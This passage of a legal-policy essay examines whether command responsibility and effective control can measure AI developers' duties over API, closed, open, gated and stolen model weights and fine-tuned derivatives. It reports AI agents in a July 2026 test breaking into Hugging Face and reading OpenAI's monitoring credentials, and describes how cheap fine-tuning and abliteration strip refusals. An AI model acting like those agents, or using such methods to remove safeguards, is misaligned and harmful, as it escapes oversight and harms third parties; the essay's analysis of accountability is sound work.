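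The comparison is weaker still for downloaders. The developer usually doesn't know who they are, and its licence gives it at most a right to sue. Its model may be indispensable to them, but that is only influence, which the ICTY has held to be insufficient. Miroslav Kvočka, for example, had "broad authority and influence" at Omarska, a prison camp in Bosnia where he worked, and sometimes gave other guards tasks. The trial judges nevertheless held that the evidence did not sufficiently show a superior-subordinate relationship between him and the known perpetrators, according to findings collected by the Case Matrix Network.

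### The director of a tea factory

The closest real case to that of an AI executive comes from the Rwandan genocide. Alfred Musema directed the Gisovu Tea Factory, which the state administered, according to the International Justice Resource Center. In January 2000, the International Criminal Tribunal for Rwanda (ICTR) found him guilty of genocide, partly because he was the superior of factory employees who had joined in massacres of Tutsi refugees.

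Musema had the ordinary power of a manager over those employees. According to the ICTR's *Factual Findings*, he had legal and financial control over them, particularly because he could appoint and remove them. This control applied on the factory's premises and wherever else they were working for it. He could have dismissed anyone identified as a perpetrator, or threatened to, and he could have tried to stop people using the factory's vehicles and uniforms in the attacks. Several groups of attackers arrived in the factory's pick-up trucks, some wearing its blue uniforms.

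Musema's influence reached much further. One witness said that people thought he had the powers of a prefect, the head of the regional administration. An expert witness testified that because the region was so poor, the factory's jobs gave its director influence even over the local authorities, whose budgets depended on the workers' taxes. The judges accepted that people in the area saw Musema as powerful, but they were not satisfied that he controlled the wider population, including workers on the *thé villageois* (village tea) plantations.

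The judges kept to that boundary in their verdict. In the ICTR's *Legal Findings*, they held him responsible as a superior for what factory employees did in several attacks. They refused to hold him responsible as a superior on a charge of rape, because the prosecution had not shown that any of his subordinates were among the perpetrators.

Musema's conviction shows that a civilian can bear superior responsibility. Like Musema, an AI company's managers can hire, dismiss and discipline their staff, so they could in principle count as superiors. But the company's customers are more like the people around Gisovu, many of whom depended on the factory and respected its director without working under him.

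Musema's control over the trucks would not have made strangers his subordinates if they had stolen one and driven it to a massacre. The findings about the trucks therefore help a prosecutor less than they may seem to, even though a truck, like a set of weights, is something the owner could have kept out of criminal hands. The case is also a poor guide to what a distant manager must do, because Musema was present at the attacks, often with a rifle, and the judges convicted him for his own participation as well.

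### Failing in a duty as a separate offence

Some judges and scholars think that superior responsibility is an offence of neglecting a duty, in which the subordinate's crime matters mainly in judging how serious the neglect was. ICTY trial judges said in the Halilović case in 2005 that a commander is responsible for his own failure to act, "not as though he had committed the crime himself", and that the gravity of his subordinates' crimes determines the weight of his responsibility. A case summary published by the Judiciary of Rwanda likewise bases a commander's responsibility on his failure to carry out his duty and exercise control properly, not on his subordinates' crimes.

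Buchan and Tsagourias favour this reading because it ties punishment to the commander's own fault. It also supports their view that a commander who takes over a weapon and learns of its past crimes must have it reprogrammed or withdrawn. The tribunals, however, have rejected responsibility for crimes committed before a commander's arrival. The Rome Statute's wording also counts against this reading because it makes commanders responsible "for" the crimes of their forces, and Spadaro reports that most scholars and judges understand it that way. Coco thinks the neglect reading could become a broader duty to take feasible measures against certain crimes, including crimes that involve AI, but only after the law develops significantly.

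Even then, the test would not automatically cover a developer. The neglect reading changes what a superior is guilty of, but the duty is still one that superiors have regarding their subordinates. This reading would make it easier to prosecute a general whose weapon kills civilians by mistake, but a company would still have no authority over strangers who download its model.

Some countries have created offences of failing to prevent crime that do not require a chain of command. *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (Slabe, 2026) describes the British model, which covers bribery, tax evasion and fraud by people acting for a company. In the fraud offence, created in 2023, the prosecution must prove that someone associated with a large organisation committed fraud intending to benefit it. The organisation is then guilty unless it proves, on the balance of probabilities,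 that it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud. The prosecution need not show that the organisation could have stopped this particular fraud, so liability depends on its precautions rather than its control.

These offences would not help the extorted company, even if Britain extended them to computer crime. The attacker doesn't act for the developer or intend to benefit it. An API customer who commits the same crime pays the developer for a service, but paying doesn't make him the developer's agent.

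Slabe, a former lawyer and policy adviser in Australia, proposes a new offence without those limits. The prosecution would have to prove that a company developed and deployed an AI system whose conduct caused harm above a set threshold, but not that anyone had a guilty mind. The company could avoid conviction by proving that it took reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence to prevent the system from causing such harm or materially assisting it. Public release would count as deployment, so losing control of the weights would not by itself take a developer outside the offence.

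Slabe's proposal differs here from one by the legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis, which Slabe also discusses. Diamantis would treat an AI system's conduct as the company's own where the company controls the system and benefits from what it does. A developer would probably not be responsible for what a downloaded copy does under that rule, but it might be under Slabe's, and the outcome of the trial would then depend largely on what the developer did before release.

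Slabe designed his offence in response to incidents in which companies were running the models themselves, and it is harder to apply to open weights. In the extortion case, a court would have to decide whether an altered copy is still the developer's system, and whether the harm came from the system's conduct or from the criminal who directed it. It would also have to decide what precautions are reasonable when the next user can remove them. If no precautions were good enough for a highly capable model, the offence would in practice forbid publishing one, and a legislature should make that decision openly.

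Slabe also cites two US Supreme Court cases, *Dotterweich* (1943) and *Park* (1975). The court upheld the convictions of senior company officers for what their employees had done, under a law that did not require the officers to have taken part or known of it. But an officer could defend himself by showing that he had been powerless to prevent the violation. This resembles the effective-control test with the burden moved to the defence, and it again concerns people inside the company.

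### Using the test to measure a duty

Superior responsibility does not make a developer criminally liable for what users do with its model. The test can still help identify who had the power to prevent a harm and how much they should have done to prevent it. Spadaro similarly denies that a weapon can be a subordinate, but thinks a superior's duties show how people should supervise its use. A commander should ensure that operators understand the system's risks and know how to shut it down, and he should obtain reports on its attacks. If the system unexpectedly kills civilians, the first incident may not be a crime by anyone, but it puts the commander on notice. He may then have to stop using the system until someone has corrected it.

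A developer that discovers extortionists among its API customers is in a similar position. It can no longer plead ignorance, and it can cut them off. A developer whose weights are on a stranger's computer can't do that, but it may still be able to warn those at risk. Buchan and Tsagourias suggest that a commander who cannot reach a weapon inside a closed network may have to warn the enemy that it is there. They also say that a reasonable commander would not deploy a weapon that he does not control, cannot reliably predict or has not tested. That standard would be very demanding for open weights, because every release gives up control. It makes more sense for a weapon, whose purpose is to do damage, than for a general-purpose model with many harmless uses.

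Applying the test to AI developers assumes that they have a duty to prevent harm. A commander has this duty because of his office. Buchan and Tsagourias call him the "guarantor" of the laws of war, entrusted with power on the state's behalf. A developer holds no such office, so its duty must come from something else, such as having created the danger, profiting from it or being subject to a statute. Applying the test also assumes that a duty can shrink gradually as power shrinks, as the appeal judges in Bemba's case accepted. Finally, it assumes that the test's measure of control is useful even without criminal punishment. Criminal courts set a high threshold for control partly to protect the accused from prison, and a regulator or civil court need not adopt the same one.

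The most serious objection is that the test only works within a hierarchy. Without the chain of command that the ICC's judges also required, it might cover the cloud company that rents the attacker its chips, the website that hosts the altered copy and perhaps even the firm that supplies the electricity. Another rule would have to identify who owes a duty, and that rule would decide the case more than effective control would. The doctrine also concerns failures to act, whereas publishing weights is an act. Asking only whether the developer could have stopped an attack fourteen months later ignores the decision to publish, which made the attack possible.

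Because of this objection, effective control should not be used to decide whether a developer is responsible at all. It can still be used to compare what each party could have done, once there is some other reason to think that they owed a duty. In the extortion case, before publishing the weights, the developer could have tested how easily the model's refusals could be removed, and the website could later have taken down the altered copy. Since more than one party can have control, the website's failure to remove the copy would not excuse the developer's failure to test.

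## How much control developers keep over API deployments and open weights

For an AI developer, effective control would mean the power to learn of misuse, prevent it, stop it once somebody has found it, and report it to people who can act. Criminal courts treat knowledge separately from control, but it belongs here because a developer's chance of learning about misuse, like its other powers, depends on where the model runs.

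*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) lists what a developer can do with a model it hosts: monitor use, limit how many requests a customer sends, spot unusual activity, cut customers off, update safeguards, investigate abuse and withdraw the model. Once somebody downloads the weights, the developer can do none of these things with that copy.

Some arrangements fall between API access and open download. A customer may install a closed model on its own servers under a contract. A developer may offer a gated download, where people must apply, and perhaps prove who they are, before they receive the weights. The table shows what the developer itself can still do in each case.

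| How the model reaches users | Learn of misuse | Prevent it | Stop it | Report it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| API access | Yes, by monitoring requests and answers | Partly, through trained refusals, filters and checks on customers | Yes, by closing accounts or withdrawing the model | Yes, with its own records as evidence |
| Weights on a customer's own servers | Only if the customer or someone else tells it | Before delivery, by training the model and choosing the customer; afterwards only by contract | No technical means, but it can end the contract or withhold the next model | Yes, if it finds out, and it knows who the customer is |
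| Gated download | Rarely; it knows who applied but not what they do | Before download, by training the model and refusing applicants | Not for existing copies; it can refuse further downloads | Yes, if it finds out, though the culprit may not be the person it approved |
| Open download | Only from victims, researchers or the news | Only before release | No | It can pass on what it hears, but seldom knows who is responsible |
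| Leaked or stolen weights | Only from outside, and it may not know of the theft | Only beforehand, through security and training | No, though it can ask websites to remove copies | It can report the theft, and any misuse it hears of |

Limiting a model's weights to approved users works only as long as none of them shares the weights. In early 2023 Meta gave its first LLaMA model only to researchers whose applications it had approved, and about a week later somebody posted the weights on a file-sharing network.

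Even a developer that offers its model only through an API cannot prevent all misuse. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) reported in the *International AI Safety Report* that sophisticated attackers given ten attempts could get past safeguards about half the time. The developer's control therefore depends heavily on whether it notices the misuse that gets through and how it responds.

### Closing accounts and switching models off

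In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that state-sponsored hackers had used its model Claude to try to compromise American government systems (Porcaro, 2026, *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*). Anthropic said it had closed the accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, also credits the company with shutting down Chinese state-sponsored attempts to abuse Claude for cyberattacks.

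The hackers had already got Claude to help them, so its refusals had failed. But Anthropic could still detect, stop and report the misuse because every request went through servers it could monitor. Even if a banned customer returns under another name or switches to another model, the developer's records may help investigators identify who was behind the account.

A developer can also switch off a hosted model for everyone, as Anthropic did on 12 June 2026. That day, the US Commerce Department told the company that it needed an export licence to give any foreign person access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. According to *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026), Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models worldwide. The order had arrived at 5:21 that afternoon, according to an Anthropic statement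 quoted by Willison (2026).

This was an extreme use of a developer's power to stop serving its models, and it cut off American customers to whom the order did not apply. Anthropic had complete control over whether the models ran but knew too little about its users to cut off only those the order covered. A developer that knows more about its customers can act against a few of them without cutting off the rest, though this means customers give up some privacy.

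### The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026

A developer can have all these powers and still fail to use them in time. OpenAI was testing two models' hacking ability on its own computers when they broke into Hugging Face. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. No customer was involved, and OpenAI could have shut both models down at any moment, so it had at least as much control as any API developer.

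OpenAI had warnings before the break-in. On 27 June a monitoring tool alerted the company to suspicious activity in its research systems. Staff traced it to the hacking test but advised that stopping the run was unnecessary. On 5 July another alert led them to evidence that AI agents had taken over an internal software service. Staff took the service offline and made repairs, and the company resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. By the next day, agents had reached the public internet.

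The agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. They ran their own code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). KQED reported that Hugging Face detected and ended the intrusion without OpenAI's help. On 16 July, Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent system had hacked it. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. After further alerts on 19 July, OpenAI's staff investigated and found evidence on 20 July that OpenAI's own agents were involved.

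OpenAI discovered its part in the intrusion nearly a week after it ended. By then Hugging Face had called the FBI, according to Reuters' *OpenAI failed to detect rogue AI agent for days, sources say* (2026). An OpenAI spokeswoman said the Reuters story contained several inaccuracies but did not identify them. OpenAI's later technical report gives much the same dates.

Once OpenAI knew, it quickly stopped the test, informed Hugging Face on 20 July and told the public on 21 July. By 23 July it had reported shutting down all work with that family of research models and had locked away the weights, but it found another copy still in use and shut it down on 29 July.

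OpenAI had deliberately run the test without some of its product safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. It later applied its automatic review system to records from the incident and found that the system would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. In a follow-up test, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell by a factor of more than a hundred when they ran with ChatGPT's normal instructions and surrounding software. OpenAI had good reason to switch off safeguards that would have distorted the measurement, but the review system could presumably have alerted staff without blocking the models, which would have interfered much less with the test.

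California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the company knowingly developed advanced models without necessary safeguards and misled the public about safety, and that its conduct is a public nuisance under state law. He wants a judge to order changes and make the company give up any profits from the practices he calls risky (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Bonta considers the Hugging Face hack "entirely foreseeable" because of OpenAI's poor security practices (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). He also described it as one of "80 known incidents" (The Straits Times, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*).

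OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. That claim has some support, since Anthropic and Meta have both said that their models hacked real systems during pre-release testing. If the problem is common, that may affect what precautions a court thinks reasonable, but it does not show that OpenAI was unable to stop its own test.

### Whether an unused power counts as control

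In August 2026 a coalition of 15 US states complained of OpenAI's "inability or unwillingness" to ensure that its products were safe (Iowa Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI*, 2026). The two lead to opposite results under the effective-control test, because a company that could not stop its agents lacked control over them, while one that could have stopped them but didn't had control and failed to use it.

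An unused power therefore still counts as control, if it is real. Superior responsibility punishes failures to act, so a failure to act cannot prove that control was lacking. Any other rule would encourage developers not to monitor their customers. A company that switched off its monitoring to save money could say that it had no control over its customers, while a competitor that monitored carefully would take on responsibility by doing so.

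But a formal power does not guarantee the material ability to use it, which is why the ICC's signs of control include whether people obeyed the commander. Terms of use that let a developer inspect customers' activity give it little control if it has no staff or software to do the inspecting. Reuters' sources said that OpenAI often ran several tests at once, which produced so much data that employees sometimes struggled to keep up. A company in that position might say that it could not have read everything in time, but this excuse is weaker because the company decided how many tests to run and how many people to assign to them.

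On 27 June, OpenAI's staff knew that something odd was happening and looked into it. They could have stopped the run but decided not to. That decision was not necessarily negligent. Nobody had yet attacked Hugging Face, and the appeal judges in Bemba's case warned against judging such choices with hindsight. By 7 July, the company had much more reason for caution, because it had just found that agents had taken over one of its internal services. OpenAI has conceded that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

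During the intrusion, from 11 to 13 July, OpenAI could still stop the agents but did not know that it needed to. Military commanders can be held responsible for crimes they should have known about. If a court applied that standard to OpenAI, the earlier alerts would be the main evidence against it. The alerts would not prove that anyone should have expected an attack on Hugging Face in particular, but the trial judges in Bemba did not require a commander to know the details of every crime.

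### Why nobody can recall a release

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model it hosted. Outside evaluators found that the new version was excessively flattering and encouraged self-harm, so OpenAI restored an earlier version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) contrasts this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model that users were downloading from Hugging Face more than three million times a month. If evaluators had found the same problems in that model, OpenAI could not have recalled the copies users had already downloaded.

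GPT-4o ran on servers OpenAI controlled, so when the company changed the version those servers loaded, it changed the model for every user. But each person who downloads gpt-oss-120b has a separate copy. OpenAI could delete its own copy and ask Hugging Face to do the same, which would make the model harder to find, but anyone who had already downloaded it would still have it and could post it again.

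The developer also cannot repair a copy of the weights remotely. It can publish a better version, but the owner of the old one has to choose to install it. Most drivers have good reason to bring in a recalled car because they want working brakes, but an extortionist whose model does what he asks has every reason to keep it.

Because release is irreversible, what the developer learns beforehand matters a great deal. Casper and colleagues recommend more research into staged deployment, in which a developer first gives people limited access and watches for unexpected uses while it can still change its plans to publish the weights. For example, a company might offer a model through an API for a few months and correct mistakes during that time. Staged deployment will not reveal every kind of misuse, since people with criminal plans may prefer to wait for a version that nobody is monitoring.

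### How little training removes the safeguards

Safeguards included in an open-weight release give the developer limited power to prevent misuse. Anyone who runs the model can leave out filters published alongside the weights. Safeguards built into the weights are harder to remove, but often only slightly.

In November 2025, Bengio and colleagues reviewed research on techniques meant to make models resist harmful modification, including "unlearning", which tries to remove dangerous knowledge from a trained model. Studies had shown that fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples could reverse the effects of these techniques. Ordinary refusal training had already proved fragile. Toh and Jain describe an experiment in which researchers spent less than $200 on computing to undo the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, a Meta model from 2023. Another team did much the same to the models it tested,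 using about a hundred examples.

Some of these findings concern old models, and a particular safeguard on a newer model may take longer to remove. But Casper and colleagues expect that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so practical defences can at most make the work onerous. That is still useful, because a defence that raises the cost from $200 to $200,000 would stop many criminals, though not a hostile government.

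Fine-tuning can also remove the protections of closed models. Toh and Jain cite researchers who did this to one model through the fine-tuning service that its developer sold to customers. But the developer can detect what a customer of such a service is doing and withdraw access, so it keeps control of the altered model.

Filtering the training data is more promising, because a model that was not trained on a dangerous subject has less to reveal about it when somebody removes its refusals. One team cited by Casper and colleagues filtered a model's data with less than one per cent of the computing needed to train it, and substantially reduced its knowledge of subjects related to biological weapons. The filter also removed many harmless documents. A different filter applied to gpt-oss was ineffective, so the results seem to depend on how the filtering is done.

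It is also unclear how much filtering could help in the extortion case. Attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge of computer security, and Casper and colleagues leave open whether filtering can separate such closely intertwined abilities. A developer could leave out material on making pathogens and still have a useful general-purpose model. If it left out everything an intruder might use, the model would probably be much worse at protecting networks and perhaps at programming.

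### Powers held by websites and cloud companies

In the extortion case, the website hosting the altered copy can take it down and see which account uploaded it and how often people have downloaded it. A company that hosts an open-weight model has nearly the same powers as an API developer. Porcaro, who wants companies to pay for harm from advanced AI no matter how careful they were, suggests the hosting provider and the user might be jointly liable.

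Cloud companies have some control over who runs large models because the hardware is expensive. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) estimated in *Beyond Release* that running Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on one's own hardware required at least eight specialised chips, costing about $200,000 in total, excluding servers. For DeepSeek v3, a Chinese model, the chips cost about $256,000. People who cannot afford the hardware can rent it from a cloud company, but the company can close their account. Cloud companies don't have this control over models small enough to run on a personal computer, such as some that DeepSeek made by distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a large one.

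A cloud company knows who pays for its machines but does not normally monitor what its customers do on them. The website can remove the altered copy but cannot see what people do after downloading it. In the extortion case, neither company would have much reason to act until someone reported the misuse. The developer may be well placed to report it, because it knows its own model and might recognise an altered version more easily than anyone else. It could ask the website to remove the copy and tell other sites what to look for.

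Reporting misuse therefore gives a developer of open weights a partial substitute for an API developer's power to stop it. Reporting depends on information from outside, which may arrive late or not at all. Researchers are working on ways to trace models and their output, such as watermarks (hidden signals in the output), but Bengio and colleagues warn that people can remove or forge these signals, sometimes quite easily. Khawam argues that governments can still use export controls to reduce the risks of published weights if they apply them at the right chokepoints. Rented computing power is an obvious chokepoint, at least for the largest models.

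### A closed model on the Pentagon's systems

A developer can lose most of its control over a model without publishing its weights. Since March 2025 the US defence department has used versions of Claude made for national security work, through other companies' platforms. Anthropic's terms allowed many uses, including offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In the autumn of 2025 the department demanded that Anthropic allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but refused to drop those two.

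The government responded in February and March 2026 by declaring Anthropic a risk to its supply chain. It argued, among other things, that the company might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. The dispute therefore came to include how much control a developer has after delivery. In April the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit told both sides to address whether, and how, Anthropic could affect its models before or after the Pentagon received them. Anthropic answered that once the Pentagon had deployed a model, the company could not see how it was used, had no technical ability to control it and had no "kill switch", according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026).

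The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from a separate case in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives a more detailed account. By August it was undisputed that Anthropic could not "access, alter, or shut down" a model on the department's systems. Anthropic also could not read the department's prompts or see the risk scores that a monitoring tool gave them, and the tool could not intervene. To change the model, Anthropic would have had to train a new one, which the department and its cloud providers would have tested before approving. The judge called the limits on use purely contractual.

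Developers have an interest in playing down their control, both in a dispute like this one and in a claim for damages. The finding in this case is more convincing than a company's own word because the government had strong reason to prove that a back door existed and eventually abandoned the argument. The judge ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. On 25 September the appeals court in Washington ruled against the company in the parallel case, under a different statute, reasoning that weighing the risks of new technology was part of the defence secretary's responsibility. One judge dissented. Anthropic asked for a rehearing in October, and the case was still pending in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

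Anthropic had little more technical control over these copies than it would have had over published weights. But it knew who had the model, and it had chosen that customer. It could object to a use it heard about, end its dealings with the department or decline to supply the next version. It could also learn from contractors how the department used Claude. The department complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the technology's use in one operation, but it identified nothing the company had done to stop that use. Amodei confirmed that Anthropic had no objection.

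If an officer used Claude to plan a war crime, his superiors would have effective control, since they could forbid it, discipline him and take the system away from him. Anthropic's part would mainly be its decisions before delivery about how to train the model, whom to supply and on what terms. The label "closed" is therefore a poor guide to what a developer can do, because the developer of a closed model can have almost as little access as the public once the model runs on a customer's own network.

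### Stolen weights

A developer loses the same technical control when its weights are stolen as when it publishes them. The thief can run the model, change it and pass it on, and the developer can do nothing to the copies. A company that publishes its weights can weigh the consequences before deciding to give up control, but a company whose weights are stolen makes no such decision, so any blame must come from something else, such as weak security or a long delay in telling anyone.

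Yamashita is a closer parallel here than a general who hands over his troops, because an enemy destroyed much of his control. But a developer can do more in advance than he could. It can restrict which employees have access to the weights, keep fewer copies and watch for unusually large data transfers. The July break-in suggests how difficult this may be. While OpenAI's agents were attacking Hugging Face, they also broke into OpenAI's own systems and could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for its security monitoring tool. An outside attacker with similar abilities might look for weights instead of test answers.

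A stolen model may also be more dangerous than a published one. The developer may have planned to rely on monitoring and account bans and never prepared the model for use without them. A thief might even take a research version that has had no refusal training. Because a developer can foresee this, one that doesn't plan to publish its weights has a reason to protect those of its most capable models more carefully than a company that does.

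The power to report matters most after a theft, because the developer and the thief may be the only ones who know about it, whereas everyone can find out about published weights and prepare for them. With a prompt warning, the police can start an investigation, websites have a clear reason to refuse copies, and other companies know what kind of attack to expect. If the attacker in the extortion case had used a stolen model, and the developer had kept the theft quiet for months to protect its reputation, the company that lost its files would have a complaint about the delay, however a court judged the developer's security.

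## Who answers for a fine-tuned derivative

The attacker in the extortion case used a derivative of the model that the developer published. A stranger had made it by changing the weights until the model stopped refusing harmful requests. The developer could therefore argue that the attacker used someone else's model. The strength of that argument depends on how much the stranger changed, where the harmful ability came from and what he made the derivative for. These considerations often support different conclusions about who is responsible.

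### How people make derivatives

Full fine-tuning adjusts all of a model's weights. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) uses fewer computing resources because it leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of extra numbers that modify their effect. Whoever trains these numbers can publish them as a separate file, called an adapter, which users combine with their own copy of the model. The adapter contains none of the developer's weights but is useless without them.

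Merging combines the weights of two or more models, for example by averaging them, and requires no further training. Someone might combine one model that no longer refuses harmful requests and another that reasons better.

People can also remove refusals without fine-tuning, by a technique called abliteration. When a model is about to refuse, its internal activity tends to shift in a characteristic direction. The person modifying the model finds that direction by comparing its activity on harmful and harmless requests, then alters the weights to suppress it. This used to require a working knowledge of the model's internals. According to *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), a survey by the AI security company 10a Labs, a free tool called Heretic reduced it to a single typed command in November 2025.

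A developer takes part in making a derivative when a customer fine-tunes its closed model through an API, because the training runs on the developer's computers, but not when a stranger alters a downloaded copy. When the fine-tuning happens through an API, the developer can screen the customer's examples first, but screening sometimes fails. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) describes an experiment in which researchers covertly fine-tuned GPT-4 through OpenAI's API to act on harmful instructions.

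### How many harmful derivatives there are

Nobody knows how many fine-tuned derivatives exist, because people can keep them private, but researchers have counted many of those on public websites. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) looked for image models altered to depict real, identifiable people. They collected every variant tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai, a site for sharing image models, and found 34,439, with about 14.9 million downloads since November 2022. Four in five were LoRA adapters. Some makers said they had needed only 20 pictures of the person, and according to one video tutorial, the process takes 15 minutes on a consumer-grade computer.

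Hawkins and colleagues also labelled by hand 15,349 variants of two popular model families, Stable Diffusion and Flux, on Civitai and Hugging Face. About 2,080 of them targeted identifiable people, and 96 per cent of those people were women. Not all the targets on Civitai were famous; one had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. For ethical reasons, the researchers did not generate any images, so they measured the number of variants and downloads but not how people used the variants.

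10a Labs looked for text models by searching Hugging Face by keyword and crawling the pages of known makers, then had GPT-5 sort the 17,727 results. It counted 3,471 original "uncensored" models published between January 2024 and early March 2026, along with 547 merges and 8,164 compressed copies that run on ordinary computers. Makers published about 89 originals a month before Heretic appeared and about 338 a month afterwards. People other than the original maker produce most of the compressed copies, so a model usually remains available after its maker's page disappears. If the website in the extortion case had taken down the stranger's upload, the attacker might easily have found a copy elsewhere.

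*Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) had counted 11,598 uncensored models among more than 700,000 on Hugging Face, but it used a different method, so the two totals don't reveal a trend.

Uncensored models are not necessarily harmful. 10a Labs also found 1,643 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub that used or recommended such models. It classed a quarter as explicitly malicious, meaning designed for purposes such as hacking, fraud or writing malware. The rest could have served legitimate or harmful purposes. Williams and colleagues found verified cases of harm from modified models "surprisingly scarce", perhaps because it is hard to prove that a modification caused the harm. Sexual imagery is the main exception. According to Casper and colleagues, altered open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse.

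### Safeguards lost by accident

People who fine-tune a model can damage its safety without meaning to. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) cites several studies in which fine-tuning on just 100 harmless examples caused severe damage. A filter for harmful text would not flag those examples, so a developer that screens its customers' data could miss the problem too.

*Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) reports that fine-tuning made three medical models (Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe) less safe and a fourth, UltraMedical, safer. A likely reason for the harm is that training on clinical questions rewards a model for doing what the user asks, which may weaken its tendency to refuse. The UltraMedical result suggests that a careful modifier can avoid this, though the other three suggest that doing so takes deliberate effort.

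Accidental damage can also spread. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) treats it as a supply-chain risk, because an organisation may download someone else's fine-tuned model and use it without repeating the original safety training. If a hospital published a medical model that had accidentally lost its refusals, a criminal could use it just as he could the stranger's copy. The hospital would be at fault mainly for failing to test the model again before publishing it.

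### One third of the original training

Responsibility for a derivative could depend on how much the modifier changed. The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, usually the company that developed it and put it on the EU market. The Act does not specify when someone who alters a model becomes the provider of the result. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), reproduced in PPC Land (2025), this happens only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (roughly, its potential for large-scale harm). The Commission's indicative test is whether the modification took more than a third of the computation used to train the original.

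Suppose the developer's model has 100 billion weights and took 10^25 arithmetic operations to train. The threshold is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per weight for each token (a word or part of a word) in the data. The original training would have used about 17 trillion tokens, and a modifier would have to train on more than 5.5 trillion to become a provider. An ordinary fine-tune might use 10 million tokens, about as much text as a hundred novels, which would take 6 × 10^18 operations, or roughly 1/550,000 of the threshold.

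The stranger could have used far less compute. Training the model on a hundred examples of 500 tokens each, three times over, would take about 9 × 10^16 operations, or about one 37-millionth of the threshold. Merging and abliteration involve almost no training. By this measure, the altered copy is still the developer's model.

A modifier who cannot find out or estimate the original model's training compute may use a threshold of a third of 10^25 operations for a model with systemic risk, or a third of 10^23 for any other. The deepfake makers would fall below these thresholds too. A graphics card running at a hundred trillion operations a second for 15 minutes would perform only about 1/370,000 of the operations needed to reach the lower one.

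The European Commission intended the threshold to be high, and its *General FAQ* says that modifiers become providers only in "exceptional circumstances". Modifiers that become providers have to document only their own changes and new training data. This spares thousands of small businesses from paperwork about models they did not train. The Commission made the threshold relative because training on the same data takes more computation for a larger model. It also reasoned that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the model's systemic risk.

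The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) adds that the guidelines leave open whether several smaller modifications by the same person count together. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would soon exceed the 10^25 threshold and that the Commission had not committed to updating it. If the Commission raised it, the larger fallback would rise too, and even fewer modifiers would become providers.

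A more basic problem is that computation is a poor measure of danger. Williams and colleagues describe research on cheap ways to improve a finished model. Most of these raised its test scores more than training it with five times as much computation would have. Fine-tuning typically cost less than one per cent of the original training. In *The regulation of fine-tuning*, Hacker and Holweg imagine an organisation that fine-tunes a powerful model on hate speech. If only the original developer had a provider's duties, nobody would have to assess the new danger, because the developer did not do the fine-tuning and may not know about it. The one-third threshold leaves much the same gap. Hacker and Holweg would also check whether the modification creates or increases a risk.

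### Where the harmful ability came from

A court could instead ask whether the harm came from the original model or from the modification. Hacker and Holweg suggest keeping a copy of the original model and testing it separately. If the original does not show the harmful behaviour under standard conditions, the fault probably lies with the modification. Suppose a fine-tuned model falsely accuses a law professor of a crime because the new training data contained reports of similar accusations at his university. If the original never makes the accusation, the modifier introduced the error.

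This test works less well when the modification removed a safeguard. In the extortion case, the original model would refuse to help with the break-in, so it would pass the test and the stranger would appear to be at fault. But he may have taught it nothing about hacking. If the original can carry out the same attack once someone gets around its refusals, the ability came from the developer's training, although the stranger still made the model more dangerous by removing the safeguard.

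A fair test would compare the fine-tuned copy with the original, both with the original's refusals working and with them disabled. If only the fine-tuned copy could break into the network, the stranger who altered it added the ability, and the developer has a good defence. If the original could also do it with its refusals disabled, the developer supplied an ability that the stranger made available. Both then contributed to the harm, and a court would have to divide responsibility between them.

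Hacker and Holweg think the original developer generally should not be liable for risks that come only from how someone else applies the model, but they make exceptions, including for foreseeable misuse and for failure to warn of known limitations.

### What the modifier wanted

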